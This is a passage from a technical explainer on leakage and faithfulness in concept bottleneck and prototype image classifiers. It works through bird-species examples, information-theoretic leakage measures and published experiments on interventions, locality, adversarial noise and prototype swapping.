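A head can also have a low count when its features already contain the label. The identity head, for example, has an NEC of 1. De Santis and colleagues, who propose a related count for single decisions, report that VLG-CBM still leaks because of how it obtains its labels. The detector searches each photograph only for concepts listed for that photograph's class. If "crested head" were on the cardinal's list but not the blue jay's, every jay would be labeled uncrested. A concept that appears on only one list can have a positive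 label only in photographs of that class, so the unit that learns it may learn the class instead, whatever the concept is called. Limiting the number of concepts therefore catches a head that recovers the class from many meaningless scores, but can miss one that uses a few scores shaped by the label.

### Fixing the head in advance

In all of these models, the head learned its weights from the scores it received, so it could compensate for whatever they contained. In the two-feature example, turning the features left the prediction unchanged only because the weights turned too. If the weights had stayed at 3 and −4 for the cardinal and 4 and 3 for the tanager, the turned features of 2.6 and 1.8 would have given the cardinal 0.6 points and the tanager 15.8, so the model would have named the wrong bird.

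Schmalwasser and colleagues used this idea as a test. They worked with artificial images of simple objects, such as a red striped square, whose shape, colour and texture they knew. They placed two heads on each concept layer. One was trained on the layer's scores, and the other applied a fixed, correct rule for identifying objects from their concepts. When the layer had learned its concepts from the right images with correct labels, both heads were always right. When it had learned the same concepts from visually different images, such as abstract patterns, the trained head was still right every time, but the fixed head was right only 21 per cent of the time.

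A layer built by the VLG-CBM method did worse still, scoring 100 per cent with the trained head but only 4 per cent with the fixed one, where guessing would give 2.8. Schmalwasser and colleagues blame the object detector, which was trained on natural photographs and mostly failed to recognise geometric shapes on a white background. The result is therefore weak evidence of how VLG-CBM performs on birds, but it does show that a trained head can completely hide bad concept scores.

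Koh and colleagues' independent training also fixes the head before it receives the backbone's scores. This prevents the head from decoding extra information from the scores, which may explain part of the method's higher error on the birds. A fixed head does constrain the scores, because each one has to behave like its concept for the head's sums to be correct. But the head would still work if the backbone identified the species first and then output the concept scores associated with that species.

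## Whether a concept score means what its name says

A concept score can correctly indicate its concept and still give the head information that its name doesn't mention, as the crest score with a hidden species code did. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of western gulls and herring gulls, all with yellow beaks, and a unit named "yellow beak" outputs 0.95 for each western gull and 0.80 for each herring gull. The unit is correct on every photograph, but its score also identifies the species, which can't be determined from the presence of a yellow beak alone.

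### The extra bit

Information theory offers a way to measure this leakage. The entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p

where the p are the probabilities of the possible values. For two equally common species, H is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

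I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty about the species that remains for someone who knows C.

| What the head receives | Western gull | Herring gull | Uncertainty left | Information about the species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concept | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Concept score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A head trained on these scores is likely to use the difference. Suppose it gives the western gull a lead of 40 × (p − 0.875) points, where p is the beak score. The lead is then +3 for every western gull and −3 for every herring gull, so the model is always right. Its explanation attributes the prediction to the yellow beak, although both species have one. If a user replaces the score with the true value of 1, the lead becomes +5 for every bird, so the model classifies them all as western gulls and its accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

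*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) described the problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) credits that paper with showing that continuous scores let the head use information about other concepts or about the label. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for the finding that sequential training leaks about as much as joint training. In sequential training, the concept scores are learned without the label loss, so that loss cannot have added information about the species to them. The output of a network that has learned to detect beaks may still contain traces of other features, and a head fitted to that output will use them.

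### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn the comparison in the table into a measure, the concepts-task leakage score. For concept i it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where cᵢ is the concept's true value, ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and y the label. A useful concept ought to tell us something about the species, so the formula subtracts the information that the true value contains. Dividing by H(y) keeps the result between 0 and 1. A badly learned score can contain less information than the true concept, which is a different fault, and the formula sets such cases to zero. The gull score gets (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value.

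The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between two concepts, i and j:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

ICL is positive when the model's scores predict each other better than the true concepts do. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

Four equally common species are enough to show both measures at work.

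| Species | Yellow beak | Dark back | Beak score | Back score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

It takes 2 bits to identify one of four species. The true beak colour provides 1 bit and the beak score provides both, so the CTL of the beak is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. The back score equals its concept and has a CTL of 0. The true concepts are unrelated, but the beak score reveals the back score. The two scores share 1 bit of information and have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, so the ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Both measures detect the same extra information here, because the beak score identifies the species by also encoding the back concept.

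The measures examine only one or two scores at a time, so they miss some codes. Suppose the first of two scores hides a random bit, and the second hides a bit that matches the first for western gulls and differs from it for herring gulls. Neither bit alone gives any information about the species, and the two are unrelated overall, but together they identify it. A linear head could not read this code, though a small network could. Parisini and colleagues regard leakage through larger combinations of concepts as a generally secondary effect.

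They tested whether the measures predict how models respond to interventions. They gave each model's head the true value of every concept and recorded how far its accuracy fell below that of a head trained on true values from the start. On rendered images of simple solid shapes, two models predicted every concept and label correctly. When given the true concepts, one had no shortfall and the other fell short by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the second model, which concept and label accuracy could not distinguish from the first.

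Parisini and colleagues then trained models with different amounts of concept supervision on eight datasets, six of them artificial. The correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, to 0.84, and was 0.72 on the CUB birds. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation between models, and one of 0.49 for about a quarter. For ICL, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. An earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, uses extra networks trained to predict one concept from another's score. Its correlation with the shortfall was only 0.44 on the birds and −0.06 on the skin lesions, and the measure gave high values even to models that cannot leak. CTL correlated more strongly with the shortfall than this measure did on all eight datasets, and ICL did so on five.

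The shortfall is an imperfect measure of leakage. For the two gulls, it is zero even though leakage is as high as possible, because a head trained on the true beak colour could also only guess the species. Parisini and colleagues make a similar point about interventions in general. If corrections make a concept bottleneck worse, it has leaked, but it may have leaked even if it responds well to them.

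### Where leakage comes from

One cause of leakage is too little weight on the concept loss. Leakage fell as Parisini and colleagues raised that weight, λ, but it levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, either the models learned the labels poorly or leakage rose again.

The form of the score also affects leakage. A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, but a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Raw scores, which are unbounded, leaked more than probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector, which can carry still more extra information.

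When the concepts leave out something the prediction depends on, training can put that information into the scores for other concepts, which is called leakage. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts that a pathologist reads off a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. If the network can detect signs of spread, training may encode them in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. When the researchers removed a large share of the concepts from each dataset, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

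The last cause matters for readable heads because a linear head cannot represent every rule, and training can compensate by distorting the scores. For example, a label might apply when a bird has either a crest or black wings, but not both. No weighted sum of the two true values gets all four combinations right. A head can get them all right by adding the distorted scores below and answering "yes" when the total is above 1.3.

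| Crest | Black wings | Right answer | Crest score | Wing score | Total | Total of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |

Every score is on the right side of 0.5, so the concept predictions look perfect. But when the true values replace the scores, the same head is right only in the first row. The network has worked out the "but not both" before the scores reach the head, so someone reading the head's weights would find a simple sum. Parisini and colleagues gave models with linear heads tasks that a linear rule cannot solve, and leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. Raising λ generally didn't cancel the effect. This is direct evidence that opacity can be relocated, since choosing a simpler head can itself push part of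 the calculation into the concept scores.

### What the remedies remove and what they cost

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between the two gulls, because 0.95 and 0.80 both become 1. Under joint training, rounding may not be enough to stop the scores from encoding the species. The label loss can still influence which concepts the network gets wrong, and 112 rounded concepts allow more than enough patterns of error to encode a species.

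Independent training stops the head from learning to decode small differences between scores, though the differences may remain. Parisini and colleagues combined independent training with rounding and found no significant leakage on any of their datasets, by either measure.

An information penalty leaves the scores continuous but charges the model for what they contain. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, train a model to maximise

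I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β × I(X; C)

where X is the photograph, Z the backbone's features, C the concept scores and Y the label. The last term discourages the scores from storing details of the photograph, and β sets its strength. They tried the penalty on several kinds of concept bottleneck. The table gives label accuracies, in per cent, for one of their two versions of it on CUB and on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs.

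| Concept scores and training | Birds | Birds, with penalty | Animals | Animals, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, joint | 70.8 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Probabilities, independent | 63.9 | 64.3 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| Rounded, joint | 65.0 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 84.5 |
| Rounded, independent | 64.4 | 68.9 | 83.6 | 82.3 |
| No concepts | 91.9 | | 89.3 | |

Without the penalty, the fourth row is 6.4 points lower than the first on the birds and 4.0 points lower on the animals. On the birds, independent training alone reduces the score by about as much as independent training and rounding together, so rounding adds no further loss once the head no longer uses the fine differences.

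The penalty does little harm to accuracy, and on the birds it raises it. On the animals, three of the four models lost about a point or less, and the accuracy of their concepts fell by about as much. Galliamov and colleagues also report less leakage and more reliable interventions. In theory, however, their objective is poorly suited to preventing the kind of leakage in the gull example. The beak score's extra bit incurs a penalty of β under the last term, but it adds a full bit to I(C; Y), which rewards information about the species. As long as β is below 1, these two terms together favour the leak, and only the ordinary loss for getting the concept wrong discourages it. The Minimal CBMs of 2025 target this leakage better, because they penalise only what a representation contains beyond its own concept.

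All of these losses in accuracy apply only when the set of concepts is fairly complete. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, the accuracy of an independently trained bottleneck dropped to 47.6 per cent.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Parisini and colleagues recommend that builders first train several heads on the true concepts. If even a complicated head is inaccurate and nobody can supply more concepts, they advise concluding that a concept-based model doesn't suit the task with the available data. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this would rule out most real tasks. Annotation is expensive, and builders can rarely list every relevant concept in advance. A model whose animal concepts leave out "scales", for example, will have trouble with reptiles. Language models can propose more concepts, but the resulting bottlenecks tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks,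 which suggests that the language models' lists are incomplete too.

In the notation above, a concept set is incomplete when I(Y; X | C) is well above zero, meaning that the photograph contains information about the label that the concepts lack. A model without leakage cannot use that information. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people were unwilling to give up accuracy for interpretability, and concludes that the information has to reach the label prediction somehow. Whether this can happen without spoiling the concepts remains open.

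He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part that an intervention changes and a residual R that it leaves alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

so the residual supplies what the concepts lack. The second, localisation, requires the part that an intervention changes to be as informative about the label, given everything else the head receives, as the true concept is, given the other true concepts. Otherwise the head could take the crest from the residual and ignore any correction to the crest score.

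The score for the two gulls could not meet these conditions because it is a single number, so an intervention overwrites all of it, including the information about the species. The defence therefore doesn't cover the simplest and most widely discussed kind of leakage. It applies to models that can store the extra information separately, such as the hybrid bottleneck that Mahinpei and colleagues proposed, which has unnamed units alongside the named ones.

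To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises errors in the predicted label when all the concept scores are replaced with their true values and the residual is left in place. He proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising this term maximises sufficiency. He has no such proof for localisation, but argues for it on the grounds that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first. If training always supplies the true crest value, using that value is simpler for the network than encoding the crest again in the residual.

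He tested this on birds with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. The hybrid model reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 for the independent bottleneck. Its concept scores ranked a bird with the concept above a bird without it in 93.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 93.9 for the bottleneck. The hybrid also improved when he corrected its concepts. For each species, he then compared the five largest weights in the two models' linear heads. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent bottlenecks that differ only in their random starting point. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was 2.0.

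So on the usual measures, the leaky model is at least as good as the clean one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that we cannot test whether leakage makes models uninterpretable until those who claim it does define interpretability. He adds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a clean model cannot fully explain its predictions if its set of concepts is incomplete.

This last step confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model made its prediction. With 22 concepts, neither model can fully explain the species. But the clean model's output follows entirely from its concept scores, so a reader can reconstruct every prediction, including the many wrong ones. Nobody can do that for the hybrid, because 500 unnamed numbers also go into the total. Agreement on the five largest weights doesn't show how much those numbers contribute, since many small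 terms can outweigh a few large ones. The experiment does show that a model can use extra information and still respond properly to its named concepts. This is a good argument for an open bypass, but a weaker one for tolerating hidden information inside the scores.

Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't claim that all leakage is harmless. Several leaky models in his experiments hardly responded to corrections until he added the new loss term. He also considers the worry that leakage encourages shortcuts legitimate, but sets it aside because it applies to all deep networks.

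### Corrections that make predictions worse

The new loss term tests the model with every concept corrected, but a user with fifty concepts to check will probably correct only a few. Espinosa Zarlenga is also a co-author of Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, which examines what happens along the way. It defines the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

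η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average prediction loss after correcting the concepts in S, and R(∅) is the loss with no corrections. Harm is partial if S leaves some concepts uncorrected.

Correcting a wrong concept score can make the final prediction worse. Suppose a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays adds one grade for a bone spur. On blurred images, its bone-spur score tends to be 0 even when a spur is there, and the residual has learned to add the missing grade. The final grade is right because the two errors cancel. If a radiologist sees the spur and changes the score to 1, the grade becomes one too high. Two wrong concept scores can cancel in the same way, and then correcting one does harm unless the other is corrected too.

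Verghese and colleagues prove that there is no upper limit on the harm that correcting concepts can do, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that these two conditions cannot guarantee that a model responds well to interventions, since its response also depends on the head.

They then measured how common the problem is. In an artificial task with five known concepts and between 2 and 15 unknown ones, they checked all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. Without special training, 84 per cent of the orders passed through a harmful state. This happened more often the more the label depended on the unknown concepts.

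For the birds, they trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and tested each by correcting its concepts in the same 512 random orders. They used CUB's labels for individual photographs, not Koh and colleagues' shared list for each species. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss slightly (η was −0.0019, compared with +0.0198 without the term), but 91.2 per cent of the orders still passed through a harmful state.

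To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues added a second training term that penalises the model when adding one more correction to a random set raises the loss. This penalty can change the residual and the head but not the concept scores, so the model cannot lower it by making its concepts less accurate. The share of orders with a harmful state fell to 51.4 per cent, and the worst partial harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. Concept errors were a little higher than in models trained with neither term.

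The harm was usually small. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a rise of 0.0054 means lowering the probability of the right species by about half of one per cent of its value. An order counts as harmful however small the rise, so the figure of 91.2 per cent makes the damage sound worse than it typically was. But these rises are averages over many photographs, so a correction that barely matters on average may still make the prediction for a particular bird much worse.

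Random orders may also exaggerate the problem, because they produce combinations that no careful user would leave, such as a wing that is both entirely black and entirely white. Verghese and colleagues mention this limitation and suggest training on more plausible sequences. Even so, a claim that users can safely correct a model needs evidence from partial corrections, but most earlier tests of the defence measured how accuracy rose on average as corrections accumulated.

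### The right score from the wrong evidence

A score can be free of leakage and still not measure the concept it is named after. Suppose that in a collection of photographs, every bird with a yellow beak also has yellow legs, and no other bird does. A detector that uses only the legs, and outputs exactly 1 or 0, matches the true beak concept on every photograph. Its score contains no extra information, so CTL is zero, and ICL is zero too if the other concepts are equally exact. But the score stays at 1 if someone paints a yellow beak grey in one photograph, and drops to 0 if the legs are under water.

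The gull detector could have the opposite fault. It might use only the beak and output 0.95 for western gulls because their beaks are a deeper yellow. The score would then rest on the right evidence but still leak a full bit about the species. Rounding and independent training would stop the head from using that bit, but neither would make the other detector use the beak.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues raised this second problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using saliency maps to see which pixels influenced each concept score. According to Galliamov and colleagues, the maps suggested that under all three training schemes, concept scores often didn't depend on meaningful parts of the image, although independent training came closest to what concept bottlenecks are meant to do. Saliency maps can mislead, as in Rudin's husky and flute examples, so changing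 the image and checking whether the score changes is a better test.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested in three ways whether concept detectors respect locality. A concept's local region is the smallest part of an image that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. A detector respects locality if changes outside that region don't change its score.

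Their first test used optimisation to find the most damaging change outside the region. They drew simple images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, and chose each shape independently so that the models could not learn to infer one from another. All the models identified every shape correctly, but changes elsewhere in the image could still move the average concept score by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. The depth of the network mattered more than its number of parameters. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images all failed to bring the figure below 0.6 without making the model less accurate.

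This test is very severe because the procedure may produce images that nobody would photograph. On the same kind of image, blacking out the shape itself changed a seven-layer model's score by 0.50 on average, and blacking out a different shape changed it by 0.05. For ordinary purposes, that model's score depends mostly on the right part of the image, even though an adversary can fool the model completely.

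The results for birds are more worrying. Raman and colleagues blacked out either the body part a concept describes or an unrelated part, and measured how much the concept score changed.

| Model and images | Relevant part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept bottleneck, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

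Hiding a bird's tail changed the tail-colour score barely more than hiding another part of the bird did. The models seem to infer the tail's colour from the body and head. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels, which probably encourages this, because a network can then predict the labelled tail colour by recognising the species.

Raman and colleagues give a theorem about when this is possible. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly, and s different facts about them each predict a further concept with a certainty of at least 1 − α. If each of these facts holds in at least a share β of the images, some detector can predict the further concept without looking for it, with an error of at most

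α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten such facts, each 98 per cent reliable and true of 30 per cent of the birds, the limit is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, if the facts occur independently. High concept accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found the concept, especially where concepts occur together as regularly as they do in birds.

One remedy is to train on more varied combinations of concepts. The third test compares photographs that share a concept but differ in others, and measures the largest difference in that concept's score. When the training data contained half of the available combinations instead of a quarter, this difference fell to 0.06 for the simple shapes and 0.14 for the birds and everyday scenes. But the test cannot fully separate the two faults, because the two gulls' scores would differ by 0.15 even if the detector used only their beaks.

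Experts also use context. A birder who recognises the species can usually give the right colour for a tail she cannot see. But she is inferring it from what is typical of the species, and a moulting bird or a hybrid may differ. Someone who checks the concept scores against the photograph needs them to describe the particular bird in it.

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to make concept detectors respond to the right part of a photograph without annotations of where that is. They give each concept a prototype, a vector meant to represent what the concept looks like. They cut the photograph into patches and use CLIP to estimate which concepts fit each patch. These estimates steer each prototype towards patches that match its concept's name. An extra loss then pulls the map of regions that influence a concept's score towards the map of where its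 prototype matches.

On the birds, the most influential area included the right body part for 72 per cent of the concepts, compared with 65 per cent for the label-free model and 54 per cent for VLG-CBM. On photographs of cars the figures were 72, 38 and 21 per cent. Label accuracy on the birds was 75.2 per cent, between the label-free model's 73.2 and VLG-CBM's 76.5. But Grad-CAM, the method used to draw the areas, uses nearly the same formula as the influence map in the training loss. Training therefore optimised the model for something close to this test, which makes a good result weaker evidence than it appears.

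A second test doesn't have this weakness. Jeon and colleagues blacked out the part that a concept describes and measured how much of the concept's score remained. On the birds, 79 per cent remained for the new model, compared with 87 for the label-free model and 90 for VLG-CBM. On photographs of skin disease, the figures were 66, 81 and 89 per cent. The new model's average drop on the birds was 0.18, which together with the 79 per cent implies that a typical score fell from about 0.85 to about 0.68, so the model would still score the part as present. The new model relies more on the right region than the others do, but much of its evidence still comes from elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues note that it inherits CLIP's biases, and that CLIP was not built to pick out fine detail.

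## Whether prototype similarity is the similarity people see

A prototype network shows the user a pair of patches and a similarity score. It has no concept names that could be wrong, but the user has to work out how the patches are alike. When a prototype of a cardinal's crest matches the crest in a photograph, the score may depend on the crest's shape, its colour, or something in the patch that nobody would notice.

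Hoffmann and colleagues argue that for such a pair of pictures to explain a decision, two patches must have similar features in the network if, and only if, they look similar to a person. They reason that a user who sees a likeness between the patches takes it to be the reason for the score. If the score had a different reason, the user could find it only by interpreting the feature vectors, which come from a backbone that nobody can read.

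If a network compared patches by colour alone and its user compared them by shape, they would agree that two red crests are alike. But the network would also match a red crest with a red breast, which the user would find different, and it would fail to match a male cardinal's crest with the browner crest of a female. So the condition can fail either because the network gives a high score to patches that people find different, or because it gives a low score to patches that people find alike.

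No one could meet the condition if it is taken literally, because a single exception breaks it and even two birders won't agree about every pair of patches. It is more useful to ask how often the condition fails and on what kinds of photographs.

### Noise and compression

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on the CUB birds and tested each kind of failure separately. For the first, they took a photograph that the model classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then looked for faint noise that would move the match somewhere absurd, such as the stomach. They searched with projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in small steps towards a goal and cuts back any change that exceeds a limit. The goal was low similarity at the head and high similarity at the stomach, and no pixel could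 change by more than 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

In one example, the stomach had a higher similarity to the prototype of a head afterwards than the real head had before. The photograph looked the same to a person, and the model still classified the species correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. At least one of the five moved to the wrong place in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34.

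Ordinary image networks are vulnerable to this kind of noise too, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not very surprising. It shows that similar features don't guarantee similar patches, but not how often dissimilar patches have similar features in unaltered photographs. Including such noise in training, a known defence, cut the attack's success rate to 34 per cent for ResNet-18 and 27 per cent for ResNet-34. But accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 20 points, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent for ResNet-34.

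Their second experiment is closer to what might happen by accident. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved the training photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files. Something similar could happen if a hospital collected its images of one disease from a different clinic. A person would find the original and compressed versions of a photograph nearly identical.

| Backbone | Accuracy, test photographs compressed like the training set | Accuracy, original test photographs |
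|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The photographs of the other 100 species are the same in both test sets, so the loss must come almost entirely from the species whose training photographs were all compressed. If ResNet-34 was about 82 per cent accurate on each half at first, its accuracy on those species must have dropped to about 10 per cent without the compression.

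The explanations did not reveal this. With compressed photographs, the models seemed to match parts of birds to prototypes sensibly. Without the compression, the similarity scores of the same prototypes dropped sharply, and other prototypes often ranked highest instead. The pair of patches shows a user where the match is, but not what it depends on. Proto-RSet would not help because it relies on people to delete prototypes that look wrong, and these do not.

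Hoffmann and colleagues mostly repaired this fault by compressing a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species. Accuracy was then between 74.6 and 77.7 per cent on both test sets, and the similarity scores became much steadier, though not completely steady. The repair only works for disturbances that the builders anticipate.

### Training the network to treat two views alike

PIP-Net makes this kind of repair part of its basic training. As Baniecki and Biecek describe it, the network first goes through a stage called contrastive pre-training, which is meant to stop patches that look different from ending up close together in the backbone's features. Each photograph appears in two altered versions, and an alignment loss rewards the network for giving the same features to both. With z′ and z″ for the features of the two versions at the same place, the loss is

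alignment loss = −Σ log(z′ · z″)

where the sum runs over the places in the grid. For a simplified example, suppose a patch divides a total score of 1 between two prototypes. If the first version gives 0.9 and 0.1 and the second gives 0.8 and 0.2, the product is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If the second version gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the product is only 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.71. The network could also keep this loss low by giving every patch in every photograph the same prototype, so a second term rewards it for using all of them.

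This directly addresses the second kind of failure, in which the network separates patches that people find alike. Its effect on the first kind is less clear. The alignment loss compares only two versions of the same patch, never the crests of two different birds, and the choice of alterations determines which differences the network learns to ignore.

One of Baniecki and Biecek's checks suggests that PIP-Net still finds matches where it shouldn't. Its designers reported that it could recognise unfamiliar images and abstain, but Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this. When they gave photographs of birds to PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions and on bone x-rays, the networks never abstained, and on average they accepted about 65 per cent of the birds as the kind of image in their training data.

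### Bird species explained with pictures of cars

Baniecki and Biecek's best-known experiment changes the prototypes, not the photographs. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network with a transformer backbone, to recognise the CUB birds. Then they ran photographs of cars through the backbone, replaced each stored prototype with the closest feature vector from a car patch, and trained the model further so that it could adjust. For comparison, they did the same with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species not in CUB. The table gives the accuracy on CUB birds, in per cent.

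| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |

On the first two backbones, the change to cars lowered accuracy by only 1.5 and 2.5 points. One of these models recognises the least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye matches a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. It recognises lazuli buntings, which are blue, by their similarity to blue parts of cars.

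The experiment shows that good accuracy is not evidence that the prototype pictures mean anything. The model calculates with vectors, and a picture is attached to a vector only because the vector came from it. The projection theorem has the same limitation, since it restricts how far a prototype's vector may move but not what the new patch shows. Baniecki and Biecek also tried a cruder version, assigning the car photographs to bird species at random and using them in the ordinary projection step. Accuracy was still between 68.6 and 77.1 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. This resembles the results with random concepts.

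Baniecki and Biecek chose each car patch because its features were close to those of a real bird prototype, so the model's calculation may have changed very little even though its pictures changed completely. The pictures in a normally trained model are not necessarily as arbitrary. In a normal ProtoPNet or ProtoViT, the prototypes come from photographs of the right species, and some of them may well respond to what they show. Users would also notice that a headlight is not part of a bird. The middle column is more troubling in practice, because a patch from the wrong species of bird looks like a good prototype, and on these two backbones the models lost only about two points.

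Baniecki and Biecek think people are too ready to accept such pictures, because someone who looks for a likeness between two patches usually finds one. In their own figures, one prototype in a model seemed to link black wings with black car doors, and another linked the head of a black bird with a dark car window. These links are easy to see once pointed out, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that they are only a biased approximation of what the model has learned. They also showed that someone who controls a model's training can make its explanations hide the true cause of a prediction.

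### How much of the photograph a cell depends on

Even when two patches are alike, the box on the photograph may not contain everything the network compared, because each cell in the backbone's grid depends on much more of the image than the corresponding area.

A network might have ten convolutional layers, each of which calculates a value from a 3 × 3 block of values in the layer before. After two layers, a value depends on 5 × 5 pixels. The network might also halve the width and height of its grid after every second layer, by merging 2 × 2 blocks of values. Neighbouring values then stand for pixels further apart, so each later 3 × 3 block covers more of the photograph. The square of pixels that a value depends on is 6 pixels wide after the first halving, then 16, 36, 76 and finally 156. By then, a photograph 224 pixels wide has become a 7 × 7 grid. Dividing the photograph evenly would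 give each cell a square 32 pixels wide, but a cell in the middle depends on an area about 24 times as large.

This area is called the receptive field. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated it for the backbones that prototype networks use and found that in most of them the average cell depends on the entire photograph. Among ProtoPNet's original backbones, VGG-19 had the smallest average receptive field, at about 70 per cent of the photograph. ProtoPNet nevertheless draws its box around the top 5 per cent of the heat map.

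ProtoPNet makes its heat map by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, which assumes that each cell describes the corresponding part of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues point out that nothing in the model requires this, and that swapping the rows and columns of the grid would break the connection. The heat map would then mark the wrong part of the bird, but the predictions would stay the same, because the model uses only the largest of the 49 similarities, regardless of where it occurred.

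Theel size of the receptive field gives only an upper limit on how far away pixels can affect a cell, and distant pixels may have little effect. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph, they took the most similar prototype and drew the box around its match. They then used projected gradient descent to reduce the similarity by changing only pixels outside the box. If the box contained everything that mattered, the similarity would stay the same.

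| Model | Similarity lost (%) | Similarity lost after retraining (%) | Change in the box (%) | Change in the box after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 1.7 | 24.0 | 8.5 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 8.4 | 31.8 | 30.0 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 20.7 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 0.1 | 16.0 | 9.0 |

The change in the box is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that only one of them covers. ProtoPNet lost almost a quarter of its best similarity, and its accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, lost less similarity but more accuracy (12 points). TesNet did best. It differs from ProtoPNet in several ways, but removing its special training terms made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that it did better because of how it calculates similarity. TesNet projects a patch's vector onto the prototype,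 whereas ProtoPNet measures the distance between the two.

These changes, like the optimised images that Raman and colleagues used on concept detectors, are worse than anything in an ordinary photograph. The figures show how much the surroundings can affect a match, and the usual effect is smaller.

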